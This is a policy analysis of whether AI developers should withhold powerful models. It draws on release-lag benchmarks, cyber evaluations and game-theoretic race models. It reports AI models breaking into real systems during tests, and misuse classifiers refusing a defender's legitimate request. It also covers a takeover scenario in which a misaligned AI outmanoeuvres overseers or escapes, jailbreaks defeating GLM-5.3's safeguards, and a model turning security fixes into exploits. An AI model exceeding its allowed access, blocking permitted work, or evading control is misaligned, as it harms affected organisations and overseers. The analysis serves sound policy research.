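The Hugging Face incident is also better evidence about misuse classifiers than about withheld models, because Anthropic had already released Opus and Fable and the problem was that they refused a legitimate request. Vetting defenders in advance might have solved this, and OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme after the attack. But a company that has never applied for such access may only discover during an emergency that it needs it. Hugging Face therefore advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers beforehand.

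The harm done by the refusals is also unclear. Hugging Face found an adequate substitute, but it is an AI company with the staff and equipment to run one. A hospital might have had to wait for help. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* raises the same worry about withheld models, since a sophisticated attacker may find a substitute sooner than an ordinary defender.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release, so keeping it from the public did not protect Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic and Meta had also broken into real systems during pre-deployment tests. A developer that measures its caution only by what it releases may therefore overlook much of the danger.

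### The gap between the laboratory and the public

Eli Lifland, a forecaster and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks delaying releases may even make that danger worse. He wrote *Beware delaying public deployment* in June 2026, after Anthropic had used Mythos internally for four months without releasing it to the public. He tentatively recommends that developers not delay a public release unless they also slow development and internal use.

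Lifland is mainly concerned with two outcomes. In one, an AI system with goals of its own takes over from people. In the other, a person or small group uses AI to take over. He describes a simplified path to both:

1. A company uses an AI system internally to do AI research, and the system helps build a more capable successor.
2. The company releases the successor. If the successor can take over and has goals that lead it to do so, it does. Otherwise, the company uses it for research and the cycle repeats.

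Lifland argues that testing the successor carefully before release is probably too late to prevent it from causing a catastrophe, because the system that did the research has already determined the successor's goals. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a system called Agent-4 automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned superintelligence, Agent-5. By December, the leaders of the company and the government defer to Agent-5. One of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030, more than two years after people lost their chance to prevent it.

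Lifland doubts that a company could simply refuse to release such a system until it was safe. The system might appear safe in tests, outmanoeuvre the people who wanted to hold it back, or escape, or someone might steal it. Competitors would also be pressing ahead, and the system would be extremely useful. He would therefore intervene earlier, when the company first uses a model for its own research.

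Delay widens the gap between the models a company uses and those that everyone else can see. Politicians and the public then have less time to understand what is coming. A few people have the best AI to themselves, while outside researchers have to study older models. Lifland thinks a limited release, such as Anthropic's to selected defenders, misses most of the benefits of releasing a model because it does little for public awareness.

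The two-period example assumed that waiting prevents all harm in the first period, which is wrong if the developer keeps using the model internally. The Hugging Face intrusion shows that internal models can do harm. But internal use would also carry risks if the developer released the model, so most of that harm counts equally against releasing and waiting. Lifland's argument also requires that a delay make internal harm more likely or more severe.

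Waiting for full information was worth 8, and an irreversible release was worth 4. With a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, delay would have to add 20 units of harm in the dangerous case, two-thirds of the harm from a dangerous release, to make waiting no better than an irreversible release. A hosted release whose recall would prevent half of the later harm was worth 7, so an extra 5 units would make waiting equal to it. Lifland's argument is therefore much stronger against delaying a hosted model than against delaying the publication of weights.

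Earlier release would probably reduce the internal danger if people outside the company noticed what the model could do and demanded better controls. OpenAI had not released its prototype, and the public learned about it because it broke into another company. Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not realise its models were responsible until after Hugging Face had announced the attack. But releasing the prototype would have given many more people access to its hacking abilities. Independent inspection may provide some of the same visibility at less risk. After the incident, OpenAI brought in two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved. Inspectors can't give millions of people a feel for a new model, though, and that is the benefit Lifland most wants to keep.

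He concedes that delay probably reduces catastrophic misuse over weeks or months. Over roughly one to five years he finds the effect unclear, and beyond that he thinks delay is likely but not certain to be harmful, because early releases teach people about the risks and let more defenders prepare. He also concedes that the effect of delay may depend on the type of danger. Biology probably favours attackers more than cybersecurity does, but developers can refuse dangerous biology requests with less damage to defenders.

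Lifland sketches a strategy in which developers would always keep their public models well behind their internal ones, to give defenders the largest possible lead. He thinks this might be best for limiting misuse in the near to medium term, but it would be expensive and would need great discipline. If a company later abandoned the policy, the public would face a sudden jump in what AI could do.

He thinks the biggest drawback of public release is plausibly that rivals can use a new model for their own AI research or train on its answers, which would speed up the whole field and shrink the leader's advantage. He guesses that the benefits of release outweigh this, and notes that Anthropic has tried to block such uses. He also accepts that delaying releases might be a useful first step towards delaying internal use. If so, the restriction could do good in the long run even if its direct effect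 was bad.

Lifland's opinion that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training rests on his judgment that the model posed no significant risk of a global catastrophe. A reader who thinks the risk was higher can accept the rest of his argument and still think Anthropic was right to wait. But his main recommendation, which concerns a combination of policies, is harder to dismiss. A developer that believes a model is too dangerous for its customers should at least be able to explain why its own researchers can use it safely.

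### Who has to prove what

Many of these disputes are about what should happen when nobody can show whether a model is safe. Participants in the Wingspread conference wanted the burden of proof to fall on whoever proposes an activity, while advocates of open models would put it on whoever wants a restriction.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that the law should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only if they pose an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce. It argues that risk estimates should account for confidence, giving frightening but speculative projections less weight than measured harms. It cites the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which found that experts disagreed widely about the chance of losing control of advanced AI and that it was unclear how AI would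 affect the balance between cyberattackers and defenders.

Some of that uncertainty shrank in July 2026, when OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face intrusion that the hacking abilities its models had shown in tests also worked against real systems. The commentary's other concern, which it calls "digital feudalism", remains. If open models must always stay behind the best closed ones, businesses and public agencies will depend on a few companies for a technology they cannot inspect or adapt.

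Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, applies the irreversibility argument to restrictions, warning that the effects of laws limiting access to AI models "may turn out to be impossible to undo". People with full access to a powerful model have far more power than people who can use it only through a restricted service. If laws reserve full access for a few companies, those companies may become strong enough to keep it that way. Howard therefore wants governments to be very careful before passing such laws.

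This is a serious objection to a permanent licensing system. It is weaker against a developer that holds back one model for two months, since that decision gives nobody lasting legal power. A company doesn't need to prove that its own model is dangerous before declining to publish it. But similar choices by several companies can have much the same effect as a law. The AI Frontiers commentary describes this happening in 2025, when OpenAI published an open model weaker than its best closed one and Meta suggested that it might stop publishing its most capable models.

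Howard would regulate how people use AI, but not its development. He was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 white paper that called for developers to test their models thoroughly before deployment because improvements in AI can be unpredictable. Howard replied that models can't do harm until somebody uses them, so "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity". In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test. The models were technically in use, but testing is an ordinary part of development, so the attack counts against Howard's claim.

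Timing is the biggest problem with requiring proof of harm before restricting open-weight models. The AI Frontiers commentary admits that an open model "may be impossible to withdraw from circulation" if its dangerous abilities come to light after release. If convincing evidence can come only from public use, a government that waits for it will always act too late. But requiring proof of safe public use before release is circular, just as it is before loosening a restriction, because the public must use the model to produce that proof.

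The standard of proof matters more than who bears the burden. Sunstein quotes four versions of the precautionary principle from the legal scholar Richard Stewart. The mildest is the weak form, and the next requires a margin of safety. The third requires the best available technology unless the proponent can show no appreciable risk, and the strictest prohibits the activity unless the proponent can show the same thing. Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 resembled the third, since the company released the model with the best safeguards it had.

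Sunstein also suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak signs of harm might justify only more research, stronger signs a public warning, and still stronger ones controls. Much of this may be compatible with the AI Frontiers commentary, which would let governments require, if necessary, outside testing before release and a written decision that considers the foreseeable risks. Those requirements would already place some of the burden on the developer.

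The remaining disagreement is about models whose tests are inconclusive. Jonathan Wiener, whom Sunstein cites, thinks shifting the burden of proof to the proponent risks overregulation, but supports it because the proponent is best able to produce the evidence. This reasoning suits open-weight models, because the developer can test the worst that someone might do with the model and nobody can correct a mistake after release. It is less persuasive for an ordinary hosted model, because the developer can still withdraw access and the users who would have to live with a restriction often know most about the harm it does.

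## If rivals will catch up, what does holding a model back achieve?

The two-period example has so far had only one developer. Nobody had the capability while that developer waited, so waiting prevented all the harm. When there are rivals, waiting prevents harm only until one of them releases a model with the same capability. The value of this delay depends on how long it lasts and who goes without the capability in the meantime.

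For now, suppose that one developer's caution doesn't change when its rivals release their models.

### How far behind the open models are

Developers of open-weight models are the rivals that matter most for misuse, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. Researchers usually measure how far these developers lag by taking an open model, finding the earliest closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) with a similar score, and counting the time between the two releases.

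In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest tasks need only a technical background, and the hardest need more than ten years' experience in security. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier.

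AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks, where they had to complete an attack from start to finish. The attack on one network, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on it as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for the open models of January to September 2025. It has more confidence in the short-task results because it has only a few networks to test on.

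Those figures are for the best open model. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, was five months behind on the short tasks. It did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the strongest closed models at hacking.

Other measurements give broadly similar lags. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on hacking, but found it closer overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) placed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on a cybersecurity index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. The model matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. On its general index, Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026.

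*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models using a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

| Source | Open model | What the test covers | Lag |
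|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3 |

The two figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro measure different things. Fable 5.1's lead over open models lasted 64 days, ending when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. The 93 days are the age of Fable 5.1's level of ability on December 3, and that age rises by one day every day until someone publishes a better open model.

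Lags are also uneven, because open models improve in jumps. By Raschka's scores, K3.1 Pro caught Fable 5.1 and overtook the original Fable 5 on the same day. If no other open model had overtaken Fable 5 earlier, its lead lasted 148 days, more than twice as long as Fable 5.1's. A developer that plans around an average lag of four months could easily get two months or five.

The published lags may be too short, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It also cautions that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often access open models through third-party hosting companies, whose technical faults may make the models look worse than they are.

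The lags also come from a period when most of the best closed models were on general release. Rivals could study their answers and, if the White House's accusation against Moonshot is true, train on them. A model used only by its developer gives rivals much less to copy, so they may take longer to match it than a released model. Nobody can measure this directly, since outsiders rarely know when a developer first reached a capability.

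### How soon other developers matched Mythos

Closed rivals can catch up much faster. Anthropic announced its restricted Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. By April 30, 23 days later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on general release, and AISI had found it comparable to Mythos at finding security vulnerabilities (Willison, 2026).

Whether OpenAI had caught up depends on which version of Mythos Preview GPT-5.5 is compared with. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of AISI's expert tasks, Mythos Preview 68.6% and OpenAI's previous model 52.4%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones, a test network, in two of ten attempts, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports. But a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested later, completed that network in six of ten attempts, against three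 for GPT-5.5, and was the first model to complete a second network, Cooling Tower.

GPT-5.5 ran on OpenAI's servers, so the company could still refuse requests and close accounts. An attacker who wanted an unsupervised model had to wait longer. Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and at first gave it only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By mid-September, CAISI was assessing it as an open-weight model.

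At the end of that month, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards.

GLM-5.3 is a good substitute for Mythos 5 at finding known flaws but a poor one at building working attacks. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's own comparison, in which GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding known flaws and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On one test of building working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. On another, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in six hours, while Mythos 5 completed 247.

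So the length of Anthropic's lead depends on the user. For someone who could get what they wanted from GPT-5.5 despite OpenAI's controls, it lasted about three weeks. Someone who needed downloadable weights to search for flaws waited four to five months. For anyone who needed Mythos 5's skill at building attacks, GLM-5.3 did not end the lead.

People who say rivals make caution pointless often overlook these differences. In June 2026, *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, in the security newsletter Risky Business, argued that it was too late to contain the technology. The best open model that month was GLM-5.2, which AISI and CAISI both found comparable to closed models from before Mythos. CAISI judged it "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" at hacking. The newsletter was right that open models were catching up, but the capability Anthropic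 was holding back did not reach open weights until August at the earliest.

A substitute also has to be usable. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI accelerators (specialised chips) to run Kimi K3, so most criminals and small hospitals couldn't run their own copy. They can rent access from a hosting company, but that puts them back under some supervision. The lag is longer for people limited to their own computers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best closed models within a year or less.

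### The example with a rival

In the two-period example, with a 20% chance of danger, irreversible release was worth 4 and waiting to learn the truth was worth 8. Now add a rival with an equivalent model and weaker safeguards. If the model is safe, the rival's version brings the same 10 per period. If it is dangerous, the loss is 45 instead of 30. Two periods of the rival's version are worth

2 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 45) = −2.

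Let *q* now be the probability that the rival releases its version immediately. Suppose the total is still −2 if both versions are available, since most people need only one such model and attackers will use the less guarded one.

Everything then depends on displacement, which means that one developer's release keeps a rival's version from being released or used.

| What the developer does | No rival release | Rival releases at once |
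|---|---|---|
| Waits | 8 | −2 |
| Releases and displaces the rival | 4 | 4 |
| Releases without displacing the rival | 4 | −2 |

If release would displace the rival, releasing is worth 4 whatever the rival had planned. Waiting is worth 8(1 − *q*) − 2*q*, or 8 − 10*q*, so releasing is better when *q* is above 0.4. The competition objection in its strongest form is that a developer that would have waited if it were alone should release a possibly dangerous model, because otherwise people will use a worse one.

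If release would not displace the rival, releasing is worth 4(1 − *q*) − 2*q*, or 4 − 6*q*. Waiting is better at any *q* below 1, because the developer's choice matters only when the rival does not release, and in that case waiting is better. Even a 95% chance of a reckless rival is therefore no reason to release. The objection holds only if releasing would displace the rival.

It may not need much. If the developer's release would displace the rival with probability *v*, release is better when

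*q* > 2 / (2 + 3*v*).

If the developer has a 50% chance of displacing the rival's version, it should release when the rival is more than 57% likely to release. If the rival is 90% likely to release, a 7.4% chance of displacing its version is enough. A developer that is nearly sure of being overtaken risks little by going first, so a small chance of keeping the worse version out of use can justify releasing.

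Hosted access makes the objection even stronger. A hosted release was worth 7 if recalling it would prevent half of the later harm. If that release were certain to displace the rival, *q* would only have to be above 0.1 for it to beat waiting.

The calculations so far assume that the rival releases at once, but the measured lags suggest that it would usually take some months. Suppose instead that the rival releases at the start of the second period. Waiting is then worth 8 − 9*q*, and releasing without displacement is worth 4 − 3*q*, because the rival's weaker safeguards add to the harm only in the second period. Releasing is now better when *q* is above 2/3, even without displacement.

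The developer was waiting to avoid harm in the second period, but a rival that arrives just as the tests finish will cause that harm anyway. If the rival is certain to come and nothing can displace it, holding back changes only what happens during the lag before it arrives. With a 20% chance of danger, releasing during the lag brings an average gain of 2, so the developer should release. With a 30% chance, it brings an average loss of 2, so the developer should wait, even though it knows the harm will come later.

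So without displacement, the objection is sound when a developer thinks its model is probably worth releasing and is holding it back to make sure. If the developer instead expects the model to do more harm than good, the objection fails, because four months without that harm are worth having in themselves, and worth more if other people use them to prepare.

### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

On April 6, 2022, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions, and gradually let in users from a waiting list. It had removed the most explicit images from the training data, and it blocked requests for violent or sexual pictures. In May its rival Google showed a similar system, Imagen, but declined to release it.

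On August 22, 138 days after OpenAI's announcement, the start-up Stability AI and its partners published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which could run on a good home computer. The model came with a safety filter that users could switch off. OpenAI dropped its waiting list five weeks later, on September 28, and credited improvements to its safety systems. Competition probably hurried the decision too, though the timing alone can't prove that.

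Two leading developers had been cautious, but a much smaller one made the capability available to everybody within five months. People used altered versions of Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of children and of real people who had not consented. OpenAI's filters blocked most such uses of DALL-E 2, but they could not prevent people from making these images with Stable Diffusion.

Opening DALL-E 2 to everyone in April would probably not have prevented the release of Stable Diffusion, so this case supports the competition objection less than it seems to. Stability AI wanted a model that people could run and modify themselves, which a hosted service does not offer. Academic researchers had published the method behind Stable Diffusion in December 2021, before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. People who wanted a model without filters would have chosen Stable Diffusion anyway. In the terms of the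 example, *q* turned out to be 1 and *v* was close to zero.

OpenAI's waiting list kept ordinary people from using DALL-E 2 for up to six months. That is a good argument for opening a filtered, hosted model sooner, but it rests on the benefits of DALL-E 2, not on anything OpenAI could have done about Stability AI.

The case also suggests where a careful developer's model is likely to displace a rival's. Ordinary customers mostly want one good assistant. If a careful developer releases one early, they may never try a rival's model that flatters them or deletes their files. Attackers look for the least guarded model that can do the job, so a well-guarded one won't draw them away. Displacement is therefore weakest for deliberate misuse, the harm people usually have in mind when they say a rival will release the capability anyway.

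### Whose access the restriction delays

Defenders without access to a withheld model may take longer than attackers to find a substitute. Daniel Commey builds the economic model in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* around this difference.

He considers three groups. Skilled attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a model, copy its answers, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign equivalent. Defenders have fewer of these routes. Opportunists would misuse a model if it were easy to get but would not go to much trouble for it.

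Each skilled attacker and defender finds an adequate substitute after a random time. Their chance of finding one in the next month is always the same, however long they have been looking. An attacker who finds substitutes at a rate of *a* per year waits 1/*a* years on average. The attacker needs only one substitute, so the rates for independent routes add up. With two routes that would each take two years on average, the average wait is one year.

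In Commey's baseline case, skilled attackers wait about 1.05 years on average for a substitute, and defenders about 1.43. After one year of restriction, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would already have one. Releasing the model then would help only the remaining 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders, so it would help defenders more. But if defenders wait eight months on average and attackers five years, release after a year would add 3.7 times as much to the attackers' capability as to the defenders'.

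Opportunists have almost no substitutes for a new model, so a release gives them nearly its full capability. Restricting the model may therefore stop thousands of amateurs even if it hardly slows a foreign intelligence service.

Commey then asks when broad release, meaning open weights, beats controlled access, in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers or behind vetting. In a simplified version of the model, there can be a tipping point that depends on how fast skilled attackers find substitutes. Let *A* be the total harm they would do if they had the model from the first day, with later harm discounted at a rate of ρ per year. Controlled access prevents a share of this harm equal to

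ρ / (*a* + ρ).

The faster attackers find substitutes, the smaller this share becomes. Let *N* be the net value of everything else that broad release changes: the gains to ordinary users and to defenders, minus misuse by opportunists and any permanent loss from being unable to recall the weights. Broad release is better when *N* is greater than the harm that control would have prevented, which is the same as

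*a* > ρ(*A* − *N*) / *N*.

At Commey's discount rate of 0.35 a year, controlled access prevents about 51% of the skilled attackers' harm if they need three years to find a substitute. The figure falls to 26% if they need one year and 10% if they need four months. In the four-month case, broad release is better if its other net benefits exceed a tenth of *A*.

That supports the competition objection, with two limits. First, if misuse by opportunists or the permanent loss is large enough to make *N* negative, control is better no matter how quickly skilled attackers find substitutes. Release is better if *N* is larger than *A*, even if they find them slowly. Second, the published lags aren't a reliable measure of how long attackers must wait. An open model that scores as well as Mythos on a benchmark may still be useless for a particular attack, and an attacker who steals a model doesn't have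 to wait for anyone to publish one.

### The defender-first window

In Commey's model, giving defenders early access succeeds only if a defender has protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release.

Suppose defenders deploy protection at a rate of *u* per year, so that it takes 1/*u* years on average, and the window lasts *T* years. The probability of success is

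*u* / (*u* + *a*) × (1 − exp(−(*u* + *a*)*T*)),

where exp is the exponential function. The first part is the chance that the defender beats the attacker if the window never closes. The second is the chance that one or the other finishes before it does.

Commey gives an example in which the window is nearly worthless. Defenders need two years on average, attackers find a substitute in three months, and the window lasts one year. The probability of success is about 0.11. A longer window would hardly help, because the probability would be only one in nine even if the window never closed.

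The same formula shows which improvements are worth making. Suppose attackers need five months on average, defenders need six, and the window lasts four. The chance of success is about 35%. Doubling the window to eight months raises it to 43%, while halving the defenders' time to three months raises it to 55%. These figures are invented, but speeding up defenders generally helps more than lengthening the window when attackers are about as fast as defenders, because beyond a certain length attackers benefit from the extra time too.

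Defenders tend to be slow to deploy fixes. Project Glasswing's partners found thousands of flaws, but finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix. The fix can even help attackers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but had not yet shipped to users. The model worked out what each fix was for and built attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. These attacks could have read a user's files and stolen their login details if they opened a malicious web page.

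A defender-first programme that produces thousands of fixes therefore also gives attackers thousands of clues to the flaws they repair. While attackers lack a capable model, most of these clues take too much work to follow. Once an open model can follow them easily, every week between publishing a fix and installing it is dangerous. A developer that wants to know whether restricting the model first worked should count the machines that defenders have repaired, because the number of flaws found is a poor measure of that.

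Events since then don't settle how well Anthropic's window worked. In late October 2026, a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures led people in the industry to speak of "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, took it as the moment when AI's cybersecurity risks began to materialise, but he also thought the strain on emergency responders looked like "the system working", with more people and money going into repairs. Many disclosures could result from defenders searching hard for flaws or from attackers using them, and we can't tell which from the number of disclosures alone.

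### Four policies compared

Commey used the full version of his model to rank four policies. He varied thirteen inputs, including how fast each side finds substitutes, how much opportunists would misuse the AI model and how large the benefits of release are. For each of 2,048 combinations, he worked out which policy had the highest total value to society.

| Policy | Share of settings in which it is best |
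|---|---|
| Open weights with default safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window, then open weights with safeguards | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

Each percentage is the share of the settings Commey examined in which a policy was best, not the probability that the policy is right. The inputs are illustrative rather than estimated from data, and different ranges give different shares. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of settings when he narrowed the ranges and in 32.3% when he widened them, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%.

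The defender-first window came first in 642 settings, but in 118 of them it won by less than 0.01 units. The median margin across all the settings was 0.227. In the baseline case the best window lasted 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed, and he warns against treating that length as a recommendation. Given the lags that researchers measured in 2026, a window that long would probably outlast several generations of open models.

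Open weights with safeguards do so well in the model, even though skilled attackers remove the safeguards, because many opportunists don't bother. In the baseline case, default safeguards deter 62% of opportunists' misuse while making defenders' work 13% less effective, so the version with minimal restrictions seldom wins.

How the shares change is more informative than their size. The share for controlled access falls from 25.3% to 12.9% between the slowest and fastest quarters of attackers' substitution speeds. This is the effect we would expect if the competition objection were right, and it is moderate. The share rises from 2.5% to 38.2% between the lowest and highest quarters of opportunistic misuse, and falls from 31.5% to 6.5% as the benefits of release grow. Within these ranges, the speed of skilled attackers matters less than how many amateurs a release would enable and how much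 good it would do.

Nobody has measured most of these quantities. AISI, Epoch AI and Raschka can date when an open model reaches a given score, but a developer deciding whether to hold a model back also needs to know how long its most likely attackers would take to get an adequate alternative, and how many people would start misusing the capability only because it had become easy to get. Estimating the attackers' timeline is mostly a job for intelligence agencies, which have little reason to publish what they know. Anthropic could learn something about the number of new misusers from the requests its classifiers block.

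## Does one developer's caution change what its rivals do?

Developers watch each other closely, but this report has so far treated the rival's release date as fixed. A company that holds a model back may encourage its rivals to be more careful, or it may just lose customers to them.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and neither knows whether its model is safe. Each can release at once or hold back to run tests. The table gives one developer's payoff, in arbitrary units that combine its profit with any harm it would suffer or have to pay for.

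| | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 3 | 1 |
| Developer releases | 4 | 2 |

If both developers hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one releases, it takes customers from the other and gets 4, while the other gets 1. If both release, they share the market and the risk, and each gets 2.

A developer does better by releasing whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival waits and 2 instead of 1 if the rival releases. Both developers therefore release and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the developers play it only once, one developer's caution does not change the choice of a rival that understands its own interests.

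Now suppose releasing alone is worth only 2.5, because the developer has to compensate victims or some customers avoid a company that skipped its tests. A developer that expects its rival to hold back now does better by holding back too, so joint caution is stable. Joint release is also still stable, because a developer that expects its rival to release gets 2 by releasing and only 1 by waiting.

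The outcome then depends on what each developer expects. If a developer thinks its rival will wait with probability *y*, waiting is worth 1 + 2*y* and releasing is worth 2 + 0.5*y*, so it should wait if *y* is greater than 2/3. If the rival's public promise to wait raised *y* from 60% to 70%, the developer would switch from releasing to waiting. In this version of the game, one developer's caution can therefore lead another to be cautious.

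A penalty for releasing alone can make joint caution stable even if the penalty is uncertain. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which outsiders sometimes expose a developer that ignores safety precautions, and customers then refuse its products. If a lone releaser would lose its entire payoff of 4 when exposed, joint caution becomes stable once the chance of exposure is above 25%.

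Developers can also stay cautious if they face the same choice repeatedly, even with the original payoffs. Suppose each developer holds back until the other releases, then releases in every later round. The first to release gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round. If each round counts δ times as much as the one before, the later losses add up to δ/(1 − δ), which exceeds the gain if δ is greater than one half. If the rival takes an extra round to notice, δ has to be above about 0.71. Rivals notice a public release the same day, but a company can speed up its research for months without their knowing. Developers should therefore find it easier to keep promises about release than promises about development.

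*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that the pace of AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing sacrifices safety, makes opponents more likely to race, and may bring smaller rewards than people think.

### How rivals respond in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

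Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. By cutting its safety by a small amount ε, a team raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

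*s* = μ / (*en*),

with total safety if the result is above 1. Teams take fewer precautions when they have more rivals or dislike them more. They take more precautions when μ is large, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

The model also has versions in which teams know more. With μ set at 2, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
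|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that sees a close competitor cuts its precautions to stay in front. Today's developers publish test scores for every major model, so they are probably nearer the right-hand side of the table.

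These figures apply when all the teams choose at once. The outlook is better if one team can commit first. When two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, and *e* and μ are both 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If one team irrevocably commits to total safety, a level of 1, its rival does best by choosing about 0.82, because it no longer has to sacrifice as much safety to win. The chance of disaster falls to about 12%, and the committed team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33. But the commitment has to be irrevocable, because once the rival has become more careful, the first team would do better by cutting its own precautions.

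The model probably exaggerates this effect when applied to releases. It assumes that one developer wins and that only the winner's precautions matter. Real developers sell similar AI systems side by side, and a careless developer can do harm whether or not it is in the lead.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that respond to each other continuously. Each firm chooses how fast to advance, while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Both firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high, the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern is stable, as in the two-developer game with a payoff of 2.5.

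The firms in this model care only about profit, and they restrain themselves because a disaster would put them both out of business. A loss of control over AI could plausibly do that, but most misuse is much less likely to, because it mainly harms strangers. If the developer bears little of the harm, the risk counts as low in the model and the firms race. Developers may therefore find it easier to restrain each other in research on very dangerous systems than in releasing a model that criminals could misuse.

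Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge of rivals' capabilities is dangerous, because the teams in their model choose only once and so cannot use that knowledge to reward or punish a rival. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a related difficulty. When disaster risk is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop only if its rivals stop, and if it cannot see clearly whether they have, a war of attrition follows.

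In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three laboratories that each put 50% of their computing power into making AI more capable and together face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one laboratory cuts its share almost to zero, the level that would be best for all three jointly, the other two cut theirs to 35% and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If a common rule held all three to the near-zero level, the chance would fall to 6%. One laboratory's restraint therefore achieves about 27% of the reduction in risk that the rule would.

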